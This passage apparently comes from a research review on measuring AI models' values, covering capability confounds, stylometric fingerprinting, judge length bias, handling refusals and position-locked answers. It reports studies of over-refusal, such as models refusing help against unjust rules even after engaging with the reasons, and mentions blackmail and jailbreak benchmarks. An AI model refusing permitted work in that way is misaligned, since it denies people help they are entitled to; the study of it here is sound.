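*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how averages can create such a pattern. Across ten models and ten languages, scores on a knowledge test correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of harmful prompts and at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity. After the researchers removed the average of each model and each language, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23. A model that did unusually well on the knowledge test in one language was therefore hardly any safer in that language. Removing each model's average also removes the differences between models, so ability could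 still be relevant to those differences.

Some safety scores reflect filters outside the model rather than its values or ability. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect safety scores because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Including such scores would make safety appear to rise with capability, even if the models themselves had not become safer.

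### Two readings of growing coherence

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, which they believe shows that values emerge with scale. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at reading the options, remembering facts and avoiding mistakes, so their answers become more coherent without any change in what they favor.

The logistic formula shows how this could happen. If three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a model that answers once per pair will produce a cycle about 21% of the time at a sensitivity of 1, but only about 0.06% of the time at a sensitivity of 8. Its choices also become more decisive and easier to predict, even though the utilities are the same. The decline in response bias among more capable models could have a similar effect.

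Defenders of emerging values can reply that ability does not determine which outcome a model prefers. Understanding pets and boats does not make a model prefer a horse to a kayak. A model also needs some ability to have values, since it cannot favor an outcome it does not understand. Both readings therefore predict that coherence will generally rise with capability.

Capability also does not guarantee coherence. Ajayi and colleagues found that the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest. Buchanan and Foster found that irrelevant options can change the choices even of models that reject inferior investments. These findings count against the idea that coherence is just a measure of ability, but they also weaken the claim that values reliably emerge with scale.

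A better test would compare the content of the preferences. If smaller models have the same values but express them less reliably, repeating the questions enough times should reveal a ranking similar to that of a larger model from the same family. If values emerge with scale, the ranking should change or appear only in the larger model. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences grow more similar among larger models, but this does not settle which explanation is right. Random errors make even identical rankings look different, and larger models may make fewer of them.

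### Why adjusting for capability is difficult

A researcher might try to separate values from ability by regressing each value score on a capability score and comparing the residuals. This requires many models, because the correlation between two unrelated scores in a group of $n$ models still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18.

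Wang and colleagues found that, among seven models, recognizing safe behavior on the R-Judge benchmark correlated at −0.64 with refusing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Differences between developers complicate the adjustment further. If one company makes the strongest models in a study and also trains them to be cautious, their caution could reflect their ability or the company's training. If capability and developer correlated at 0.9, the standard error of each estimated effect would be $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 2.3, times as large as it would be without the correlation. The researcher would need roughly five times as many models to get the same precision. Models from one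 company also share data and methods, so 22 models from nine companies provide less evidence than 22 independent ones.

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.72 among 19 models, between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This correlation is plausible because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. But when the researchers resampled whole companies, the interval for the correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

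Adjusting for capability can also remove too much or too little. If a company gives its most capable models the most character training, the adjustment may remove real differences in values. The capability score that Wang and colleagues used combines two tests of factual knowledge, so it may miss differences in planning or foresight.

Comparing models from the same company avoids some of these problems, because such models share much of their training. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average correlation within companies between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was close to zero. The negative correlation among the first 21 models may therefore have depended largely on which companies the group included. But most companies contribute only a few models, and a company may change its character training between releases.

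Researchers can also vary the relevant ability within a single model. They could turn step-by-step reasoning on and off, although this may change the model's priorities as well as its predictions. Supplying the missing facts in the prompt is cleaner. If the prompt states that the boss fires everyone who complains, and one model still advises confrontation while another advises silence, the difference probably isn't due to a failure to predict the boss's reaction.

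## Whether differences survive when writing style is removed

Style might explain a difference between two models even when a lack of knowledge does not, because a judge reads each model's style along with its advice. One check is to remove the style and see whether the models still differ. Authorship researchers have long tried to do the reverse, removing a text's subject matter to isolate how its author writes.

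### How stylometry identifies authors

Stylometry is the quantitative study of writing style. Its best-known early case is Mosteller and Wallace's 1963 analysis of the Federalist Papers, some of which had disputed authors. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), the analysis established that function words (common grammatical words such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions) are a stable clue to the author and depend little on topic. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) notes that the frequencies of these words reflect how a writer habitually builds sentences and links clauses.

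Burrows's Delta, which dates from 2002, turns this idea into a distance between two texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, show that it is equivalent to

$$\Delta(T_1,T_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\frac{|p_w^{(1)}-p_w^{(2)}|}{\sigma_w}$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ most frequent words, $p_w^{(1)}$ and $p_w^{(2)}$ are the frequencies of word $w$ in the two texts, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of its frequency across the whole collection. Dividing by $\sigma_w$ gives more weight to words that most writers use about equally often.

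Suppose a disputed essay uses "the" 60 times per thousand words and never uses "upon". Candidate X uses "the" 65 times and "upon" 3 times per thousand words, while candidate Y uses "the" 50 times and never uses "upon". If the standard deviations are 10 for "the" and 1 for "upon", the distance to X is (0.5 + 3)/2 = 1.75 and the distance to Y is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Y is the more likely author, mostly because of "upon".

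### When topic passes for style

The method can fail when two texts use words at similar rates because they share a subject. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) takes two common precautions, leaving out pronouns and dropping words that appear in too few of the texts. But other function words also vary with topic. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek newspaper writers. Four of ten frequent function words differed significantly between articles on culture and politics. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier could no longer identify the topic, but it still identified the author 93% of the time, compared with 96% before.

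Topic can account for much more of a model's apparent success at recognizing authors. Wang also describes an experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, who trained a model to recognize whether two Reddit posts had the same author. It ranked a same-author pair above a different-author pair 79% of the time when the different authors could come from anywhere on the site. When they came from the same conversation, the figure fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

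*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) deliberately made topic misleading. The researchers split twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups and trained a classifier on articles about one topic from the first group and another topic from the second. They then swapped the topics for the test. A classifier that confuses a writer with someone in the same group has probably failed to capture the writer's style, while one that picks someone in the other group has probably followed the topic.

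A classifier based on words and short word sequences was right 62.5% of the time and picked the wrong group 29.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the letters of less common words with asterisks, accuracy rose to 76.8% and wrong-group errors fell to 15.3%. Errors within the correct group stayed at 7.9%, so the masking mainly removed the influence of topic. The more recent *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) trains one neural network to represent style and another to represent content, and pushes the two representations to be independent.

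The design of these tests is the most useful lesson for research on values. High accuracy alone did not show what the classifier had learned, so researchers had to break the link between author and topic to find out. A value profile needs the same kind of test, one that breaks the link between a model's values and its style.

### Stripping the style from models' answers

*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) applied stylometry to language models, treating each as an author. Simple classifiers identified the models well from patterns of words, characters and parts of speech, and models from the same family often had similar profiles.

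In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues tested how much of this signal remains as style is removed in steps. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4. Random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time. The researchers first trimmed the beginning and end of each answer, then removed headings, lists and other formatting, and finally removed capital letters, punctuation and emojis. They also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the original answers and applied the same three steps to the paraphrases.

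| Version of the answers | Structural features | Words and character strings | All features combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.42% | 80.07% | 81.41% |
| Trimmed | 48.78% | 76.27% | 76.14% |
| Also without formatting | 41.88% | 72.48% | 71.86% |
| Also without capitals and punctuation | 25.59% | 67.76% | 67.04% |
| Paraphrased only | 48.12% | 68.18% | 71.86% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 23.08% | 53.94% | 55.87% |

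The structural features include length, paragraphs, lists, punctuation and repetition. They lost more than half their accuracy, and the stripping caused almost all of that loss. The combined features still identified the right model more than half the time under the harshest treatment.

However, that treatment leaves a lot of style in place. The instructions told GPT-4o mini to preserve the tone, formality, every example and every expression of uncertainty, and to stay within about 15% of the original length, so a cautious, wordy answer stayed cautious and wordy. The 55.87% shows that models remain identifiable after heavy rewording, but not after style is removed.

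Sun and colleagues found an even more persistent signal among five chat models. Their classifier identified the source model correctly for 91.4% of paraphrases and 91.8% of Chinese translations. Part of the difference probably comes from the classifiers. Sun and colleagues adapted a language model using 10,000 answers per chat model, whereas Modarres and colleagues mainly used a simple statistical classifier trained on answers to about 640 prompts. An accuracy figure is only a lower bound on the information left in a text, since a better classifier might find more.

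The summaries in Sun and colleagues' study are more relevant to values. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph removed most of its original wording and layout, and accuracy fell to 58.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in the meaning of what they write. This is plausible, but a summary of a detailed answer may be more detailed too, so a habit of writing at length could still help identify the model.

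Modarres and colleagues found some evidence of differences that do not depend on wording when they trained classifiers on English answers and tested them on Chinese ones. Classifiers using grammar and vocabulary habits correctly attributed only 16.76% of the answers, close to guessing, while those using a numerical representation of meaning reached 40.23%. But classifiers using structural features reached 35.01%, so habits of length and layout also carry over between languages.

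### What the surviving signal can be

Values could explain some of the differences that remain after writing style is removed. If one model regularly advises confronting a boss and another advises patience, a faithful paraphrase should preserve that difference.

The number of possible recommendations limits how accurately a classifier can identify a model from its final recommendation alone, though. If the classifier sees only which of two options an answer recommends, it can name only one model for each option, so with eight models it can be right at most 25% of the time. With $m$ possible recommendations, the limit is $m/8$. An accuracy of 55.87% therefore requires an average of more than four distinguishable kinds of answer per prompt. Values could produce more than two kinds, since an answer can weigh several considerations, but many of the prompts, such as requests to explain a concept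 or rewrite a passage, did not set values against each other.

Favorite examples are another likely source of differences that survive paraphrasing. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. The Llama models wrote most often about literature, and the DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the others did. A model that tends to write about programming might illustrate advice about a boss with a story about a software team, and a paraphraser told to keep every example would keep the story.

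Knowledge could also contribute to these differences. Kwon and Zou had another model grade the difficulty of the texts, and it rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's. But the topics a model favors do not reliably indicate its ability. GPT-OSS rarely wrote about law, yet it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

Traces of the original wording may also survive, because a paraphraser usually keeps the order of the points and often the shape of the sentences. Translated novels show a similar effect. Wang cites research by Rybicki in which Burrows's Delta usually identified the original author rather than the translator.

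Some of the signal may have a trivial cause. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three small models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier still identified which model wrote a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The effect is modest and these models only continued web pages, but nobody had tried to give them different characters, and they scored almost the same on tests of ability. Modarres and colleagues could tell lightly adapted models from their originals when the only difference was extra training on mathematics problems, and the adapted models became easier to identify the more strongly the researchers applied this training.

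On the original answers, Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the model 95.31% of the time when the prompt asked for an argument or advice, 87.81% for creative writing, 84.69% for explanations, and only 35.94% when the prompt asked for a rewrite of a given passage. These results may simply mean that models' answers differ more when the prompt leaves more freedom, whether in values, examples or phrasing. Values should matter most in advice, but the classifier also did well on creative writing and explanations, so its high score on advice may not be due to values.

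A more direct test would discard the text. Researchers could use a fixed list of terms to record what each answer recommends and which consideration it puts first, then check whether these records still identify the model. Accuracy would probably be much lower, but the remaining differences would be much closer to differences in values.

### How length and confidence sway model judges

A model judge has to make that kind of record, and style can affect the result. Models differ enough in length for this to matter. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for the capital of Australia. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. The typical excess was about ten times as large for the wordiest models as for the most concise.

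Judges tend to prefer longer answers. Borisov and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers of similar quality, and one by Chiang and Lee in which it systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right. Length also affects value labels. A page of advice has room to mention honesty, safety and respect, while two lines may mention only one of them, so a judge that lists values will find more in the longer answer even if both make the same recommendation.

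*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges also respond to signals that are not evidence of quality. The researchers had judges compare summaries and changed only the accompanying labels, for example by swapping the source names or adding an impressive but meaningless badge. The labels influenced both the verdicts and the judges' stated reasons. Cues of verbosity and confidence also shifted verdicts, even between identical summaries. Label bias may also have affected the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, because its scoring instructions included the model's name.

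A confident tone is especially hard to separate from traits such as humility. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues showing that model judges, unlike people, penalize expressions of uncertainty. A judge asked to pick the better answer may therefore give a careful model a lower score, which is the opposite error from mistaking hedging for humility.

One remedy, proposed by Tapwal and colleagues, is to have the judge first write notes on each criterion, with supporting passages from the source. The judge then scores the answers using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. This made verdicts much less sensitive to irrelevant cues. A judge of values could likewise note what an answer recommends before scoring it.

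### Adjusting a ranking for style

The other common remedy is to leave the judge alone and correct its verdicts statistically. In 2024, Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, began to offer rankings adjusted for length and formatting. A version that adjusts only for length is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j+\lambda d_{ij}),\qquad d_{ij}=\frac{L_i-L_j}{L_i+L_j}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the choice models above, $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly verdicts depend on length. The scores $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ compare the models after adjusting for length. Further terms can adjust for headings, lists and bold type.

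The same equation works for values if the judge decides which of two answers shows more of a value, such as compassion. Suppose model A writes 300 words and model B writes 100, so $d$ is 200/400 = 0.5. The judge finds A more compassionate 75% of the time, for log-odds of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If $\lambda$ is 1.6, length accounts for 0.80 of the 1.10 and leaves 0.30. With answers of equal length, the equation predicts that A would win only $\sigma(0.30)$, or 57%, of the comparisons.

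The result depends on a good estimate of $\lambda$, which requires comparisons with different gaps in length. If A always writes three times as much as B, comparisons between them cannot separate compassion from length, so $\lambda$ has to be estimated from other models' comparisons. Using that estimate means assuming that extra words affect the judge the same way whichever model writes them.

AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model, added a similar correction for answer length in 2024. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from length, then calculates the win rate without the length term. "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports that this made the test harder to manipulate with long answers and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena.

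AdapAlpaca, a later variant by Hu and colleagues, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so it doesn't have to assume how length affects verdicts. Hu and colleagues also argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, adjusting for length may also remove some of the credit that judges rightly give for information.

### Tying values to style and then untying them

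Regression relies on whatever variation in style the models happen to produce, but an experiment can create variation deliberately. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this by linking values to superficial features and then breaking the link, much as Altakrori and colleagues did with authors and topics.

In each test, a model first saw examples of a user's choices between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The value and the style predicted these choices equally well. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a fair, formal assistant or a harm-avoiding, informal one. The values came from the moral duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross and from Schwartz's theory. People had rated the superficial features as shallow and roughly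 neutral.

Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time and the superficial feature 70% of the time. Each model followed the value significantly less than 50% of the time. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%, apparently because the explanations often focused on the superficial features. The rate also varied widely between values. For tradition, for example, it was 51%.

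These figures measure how well models infer a user's values, not what the models themselves value. They are also not simply error rates, because the examples fit both explanations and some users do choose an assistant by its tone. Telling the models to follow the value removes much of this ambiguity, so the 33% is harder to excuse. The models did well when told which values were at stake, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring a value from examples. People predicted the choice 91% of the time, but this is not a fair comparison because they already knew the user's value. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1, and current ones may do better.

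The results are still a reason to be cautious about model judges. If a researcher explains compassion to a judge using only warmly worded sample answers, the judge may learn to detect warmth instead of compassion. The samples should include blunt answers that put the person's welfare first and warm answers that do not.

The same design could measure a model's own values. Suppose a model has to choose between two replies to a friend who asks it to lie, one favoring honesty and the other loyalty. In half the questions the honest reply is formal and the loyal one informal, and in the other half the styles are reversed. If $v$ is the pull of honesty over loyalty and $s$ is the pull of formal over informal writing, the log-odds of choosing honesty in the two halves are

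$$g_1=v+s\qquad\qquad g_2=v-s$$

so half the sum gives the value and half the difference gives the style preference. If the model chooses honesty 80% of the time when it is formal and 40% of the time when it is informal, $g_1$ is 1.39 and $g_2$ is −0.41. The value is then 0.49, which corresponds to choosing honesty 62% of the time without any help from style, and the style preference is 0.90. This is the logic of reverse-keyed items applied to writing. It controls for the style of the replies on offer, but it does not help with answers that the model writes itself.

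### When the adjustment removes the value

Adjusting for style can also remove evidence of a model's values, because values can affect style. For example, a model that prioritizes users' safety may write longer answers because it adds warnings. If researchers remove every difference that correlates with length, they remove some of the evidence of that priority.

A small model shows how serious this can be. Let $V$ be the strength of the value and $H$ a habit of writing at length that has nothing to do with it. Length $L$ depends on both, and the judge's score $Y$ depends on the value and, through bias, on length:

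$$L=\delta V+H\qquad\qquad Y=V+\gamma L$$

Assume that $V$ and $H$ are independent, with averages of 0 and variances of 1. A researcher who cannot observe $V$ regresses the scores of many models on their length. The slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}=\gamma+\frac{\delta}{1+\delta^2}$$

Only $\gamma$ is the judge's bias. The second term is there because models with more of the value write more. After the adjustment, the remaining score is

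$$\frac{V-\delta H}{1+\delta^2}$$

Wordiness now counts against a model, so a model that is wordy for reasons unrelated to the value appears to have less of it. If the judge's bias $\gamma$ is 0.5, the scores correlate with the true value as follows.

| Effect of the value on length ($\delta$) | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

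Adjusting a score for length clearly improves it when length is only a habit, but makes it much worse when the value being measured affects length as much as the habit does. Rankings such as Chatbot Arena's reduce this problem by using differences in length from one question to the next, but they don't eliminate it, since a model may write more on the questions where it takes more care.

A better approach is to measure the judge's bias directly. Researchers can lengthen or shorten an answer without changing its advice, warnings or reasons, and see how much the score changes. That gives $\gamma$ without the second term, and subtracting $\gamma L$ leaves $V$. Researchers need to check the edits, because a sentence that looks like padding may contain an important reservation. If they cannot run this experiment, they can report the scores with and without adjustment. A difference between two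 models that appears in both sets of scores is much more reliable than one that appears in only one.

In some cases, style is harder to separate from behavior because the style is itself the model's choice. Stylometry has a similar dispute. Wang describes Grieve's analysis of two columnists at the same newspaper, one who favored narrative and one who favored exposition. The difference in their function words reflected how they chose to argue. Altakrori and colleagues likewise treat a text's topic as partly its author's choice.

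Suppose a model opens its advice to a grieving user with three sentences of comfort. This could be a habit of phrasing or a sign of compassion, and the reply's length and warmth aren't enough to tell which. Researchers could test this by having the user say that a form is due in five minutes, so that comforting them would delay the help. If the model drops the comfort when time is short but keeps it when the user has time, it is responding to what the user needs, and adjusting for length would remove part of that difference. If it writes the same three sentences to everyone, including users who are not grieving, they are probably just style.

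## How refusals and answer-position habits distort profiles

Correcting for style requires a meaningful answer, but a model sometimes refuses or picks a letter regardless of what the options say. Researchers often drop the refusals and average over both option orders. Either step can change a model's profile, even though both look like harmless data cleaning.

### What dropping refusals does to a score

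Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas that set honesty against loyalty. It answers 60 of them and favors honesty in 45. A researcher who drops the 40 refusals will report that the model favors honesty 75% of the time. This holds for all 100 dilemmas only if the model leans toward honesty at the same rate in the 40 it refused. The true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if it leans toward loyalty in all 40, to 85%, if it leans toward honesty in all of them.

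In general, if a model answers $a$ of $n$ dilemmas and favors the value in $k$ of them, the reported share is $k/a$, but the share $s$ across all the dilemmas can lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{k}{n}\;\le\; s\;\le\;\frac{k+(n-a)}{n}$$

The width of this range is the refusal rate, so adding more dilemmas of the same kind does not narrow it.

Suppose another model answers all 100 dilemmas and favors honesty in 70. It seems to favor honesty less than the first model, but 70% is inside the first model's range of 45% to 85%, so we can't tell from these data which favors honesty more. A third model that refused only 5 dilemmas and favored honesty in 76 would have a range of 76% to 81%, so it would clearly favor honesty more than the model at 70%.

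The bounds allow for extreme cases. Assuming that refusals are random would narrow them, but refusals often aren't random. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about people with mental health conditions, some described as American and some as North Korean. In one set of 360 responses, all 63 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, so dropping the refusals removed the clearest evidence that it treated the groups differently.

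Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because the scoring tools that could tell responses apart mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. With Mistral as the judge, responses about North Koreans were 4.96 times as likely as those about Americans to count as biased when refusals were left out, and 3.78 times as likely when they were included. Including refusals therefore made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. Small details of the refusal filter also matter. In a second set of responses, a search that overlooked curly apostrophes missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, which reduced the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

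Refusals can also replace one kind of answer more than another. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) uses a test that offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown". The bias score is based on the share of stereotypical answers among those that are not "unknown". After instruction tuning, the smallest Llama 3.2 model in the study replaced more anti-stereotypical answers than stereotypical ones with "unknown". Its bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71, on a scale from −100 to 100. Abstention explains only part of the rise, because some answers also switched from anti-stereotypical to stereotypical.

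Another approach is to drop a question for every model if any model refuses it completely. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) does this when comparing models with European survey respondents. The dropped questions include one on respondents' left-right position and one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. This ensures that all models are compared on the same questions, but it removes contested questions, where differences in values may be largest.

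Researchers can also fill in missing answers. Didenko and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis, then checked the results by replacing each invalid response with the most common response to that item. This check is useful, but it tests only one guess about the missing answers, whereas the bounds cover every possible guess.

Neutral answers need separate treatment because "it depends" may accurately describe a model's preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing 16 values in the abstract. The models gave these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and the researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the model's forced choices in dilemmas, compared with about 0.2 when it also had to choose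 in the abstract comparisons. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Dropping neutral answers can therefore filter out weak preferences, but it can also leave too few answers to rank the values.

### Non-answers as a measurement

Shao and colleagues argue that non-answers belong in a model's profile. In their September 2026 study of nine models and seven instruments, 13.32% of the items received no valid answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 1.94%. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the rate was 34.06% in English and 6.45% in Chinese.

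Their main argument is that these gaps follow a pattern. The models left 26.67% of the loyalty items and 21.67% of the purity items unanswered, but very few of the items about dominance or harming others. A classifier given only a record of which items were unanswered identified the model 67 to 78% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers given the answers themselves reached 81 to 83%. Discarding the gaps would therefore remove much of the information that distinguishes the models.

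This makes non-answers a good fingerprint, but it doesn't show that they express values. The prompt told models to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI, so a non-answer may only mean that a model judged the item inapplicable. Other non-answers may have come from a safety policy. A model that began with an explanation could also have reached the 32-token limit (a token is a short piece of text) before giving a number. Shao and colleagues put all these cases in one category and recommend that future studies separate them.

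The category also misses many refusals. The software tried each item up to five times and kept the first valid answer. If a model declined 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would leave an item unanswered only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). If it declined half the time, that would fall to 3%. Each trait score averages the remaining valid items, even if there is only one, so two models' loyalty scores can come from different questions.

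Recording the first reply and its apparent cause would make the gaps easier to interpret. Huang similarly counted policy refusals separately from answers without a clear commitment in free-text responses to moral dilemmas. A researcher could also give the model more room to reply, and any gaps that then disappear were probably formatting failures.

### When a refusal expresses a value

A refusal expresses a value only if the model declines because it favors one consideration over another. The reason the model gives is an obvious source of evidence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the replies. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. Of these replies, 70% gave an ethical reason such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

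Models differed greatly in the reasons they gave for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o may put just as much weight on avoiding harm but decline in fewer words. Refusal style also changes between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. An ethical explanation is better evidence of a value than a bare refusal, but some of the difference between models may be stylistic.

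A stronger test is whether refusals change when the moral considerations change. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. In one request, a journalist wanted to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, although they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. If both percentages cover the same cases, the models engaged with the reason and still refused in at least 32.9% of them.

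Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusing is decoupled from moral reasoning about the rule. But the models may instead value obedience to rules more than justice. If so, they should also side with the rule when a user only asks for a moral judgment about someone else's case, where there is nothing to refuse. If they side against the rule there, the refusals are more likely a habit triggered by requests for help with breaking rules.

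*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) found that refusals depended much more on how a user framed a request than on the claim under discussion. The study asked four models to write misleading replies, such as personal attacks, to 80 claims. Refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points across claims. But GPT-5.5 refused 32.8% of plain requests, 100% of requests from a user running a political campaign, and none when asked to act as a debate coach writing examples for students.

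Kanke attributes this to surface features of the request. That conclusion is too strong, because the framings also differ in purpose. A model that objects to manipulation has good reason to help students recognize a personal attack and to refuse to write one for a campaign. The framings also differ in the model's role and the answer format, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Researchers could test whether surface features matter by rewording the campaign request without changing its purpose.

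Counting only refusals and compliance would also hide some differences. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3% of the requests, but in another 24.6% of its replies it wrote the misleading text and added disclaimers that undercut it. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. They also recommend reporting refusal rates alongside the scores for completed answers. For the honesty example, this would mean reporting 45% honesty, 15% loyalty and 40% refusals instead of 75% honesty.

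### How a position lock turns into apparent neutrality

A model's decision to abstain can depend on where the options appear. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test in which each option appeared in all three positions. On 7.8% of the items, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the positions changed. But the abstention rate for a single fixed order differed from the average over all three orders by 0.21 percentage points, because switches to abstaining and switches to answering nearly canceled out.

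The same kind of cancellation can make a model look neutral when it is choosing by option letter. In July 2026, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as a choice between consistency and mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter. Each value was option A in half of the questions and option B in the other half.

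Suppose three models answer a dilemma about honesty and loyalty. One always answers "B", another has no preference, and the third favors honesty.

| | Honesty chosen when it is A | Honesty chosen when it is B | Overall share for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| No preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Favors honesty | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% |

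The model that always answers "B" has a position lock, which means it returns the same letter even after the contents of the options are swapped. It looks completely decisive in each order, but it chooses loyalty 20 times in one order and honesty 20 times in the other. Its overall share is therefore the same as that of a model with no preference, and the lock is visible only in the separate columns for each order.

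Won and colleagues summarize how decisive a model is with an extremity index:

$$E=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}2\,|P_i-0.5|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of answers to dilemma $i$ that favor one chosen value. A model that always picks the same value in each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits its answers evenly in every dilemma scores 0. In the table, the third model's answers would contribute 0.9 and the other two models' answers 0.

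The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same in both answer orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These three models also had the lowest extremity scores, at 0.06, 0.34 and 0.48.

Some apparent locks occur by chance. A model with no preference has a 41.2% chance of giving more A's than B's in 20 answers, and the same chance of giving more B's. It therefore has a $2\times0.412^2$, or 0.339, probability of giving the same majority in both orders, so we would expect about 6 such dilemmas out of 18. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly higher. Sonnet's count of 9 could be due to chance, so Won and colleagues leave its case undetermined.

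Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. This follows largely from how the two measures are defined. A locked dilemma has a $P_i$ near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so if a share $L$ of the dilemmas is locked, extremity cannot be much higher than $1-L$. If all models were equally decisive on their other dilemmas, the correlation would be close to −1 whatever their values were.

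The scores on the unlocked dilemmas are more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its 7 unlocked dilemmas, and Sonnet had 0.87 on its 9, so neither was neutral where it responded to the content. But these scores can't be generalized to the whole test, because a model may respond to the content mainly on dilemmas where it has a strong preference. Dropping the locked dilemmas therefore creates the same problem as dropping refusals.

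A lock also has more than one possible source. A model that always answers "B" may favor the letter or the second place in the list. Huang varied the labels and the order of the options separately. In yes-or-no questions, the larger position effects in Claude models favored the last option, while the Gemini models favored the first. With other labels, the same model could favor the opposite position. A correction that works for one answer format may therefore fail for another.

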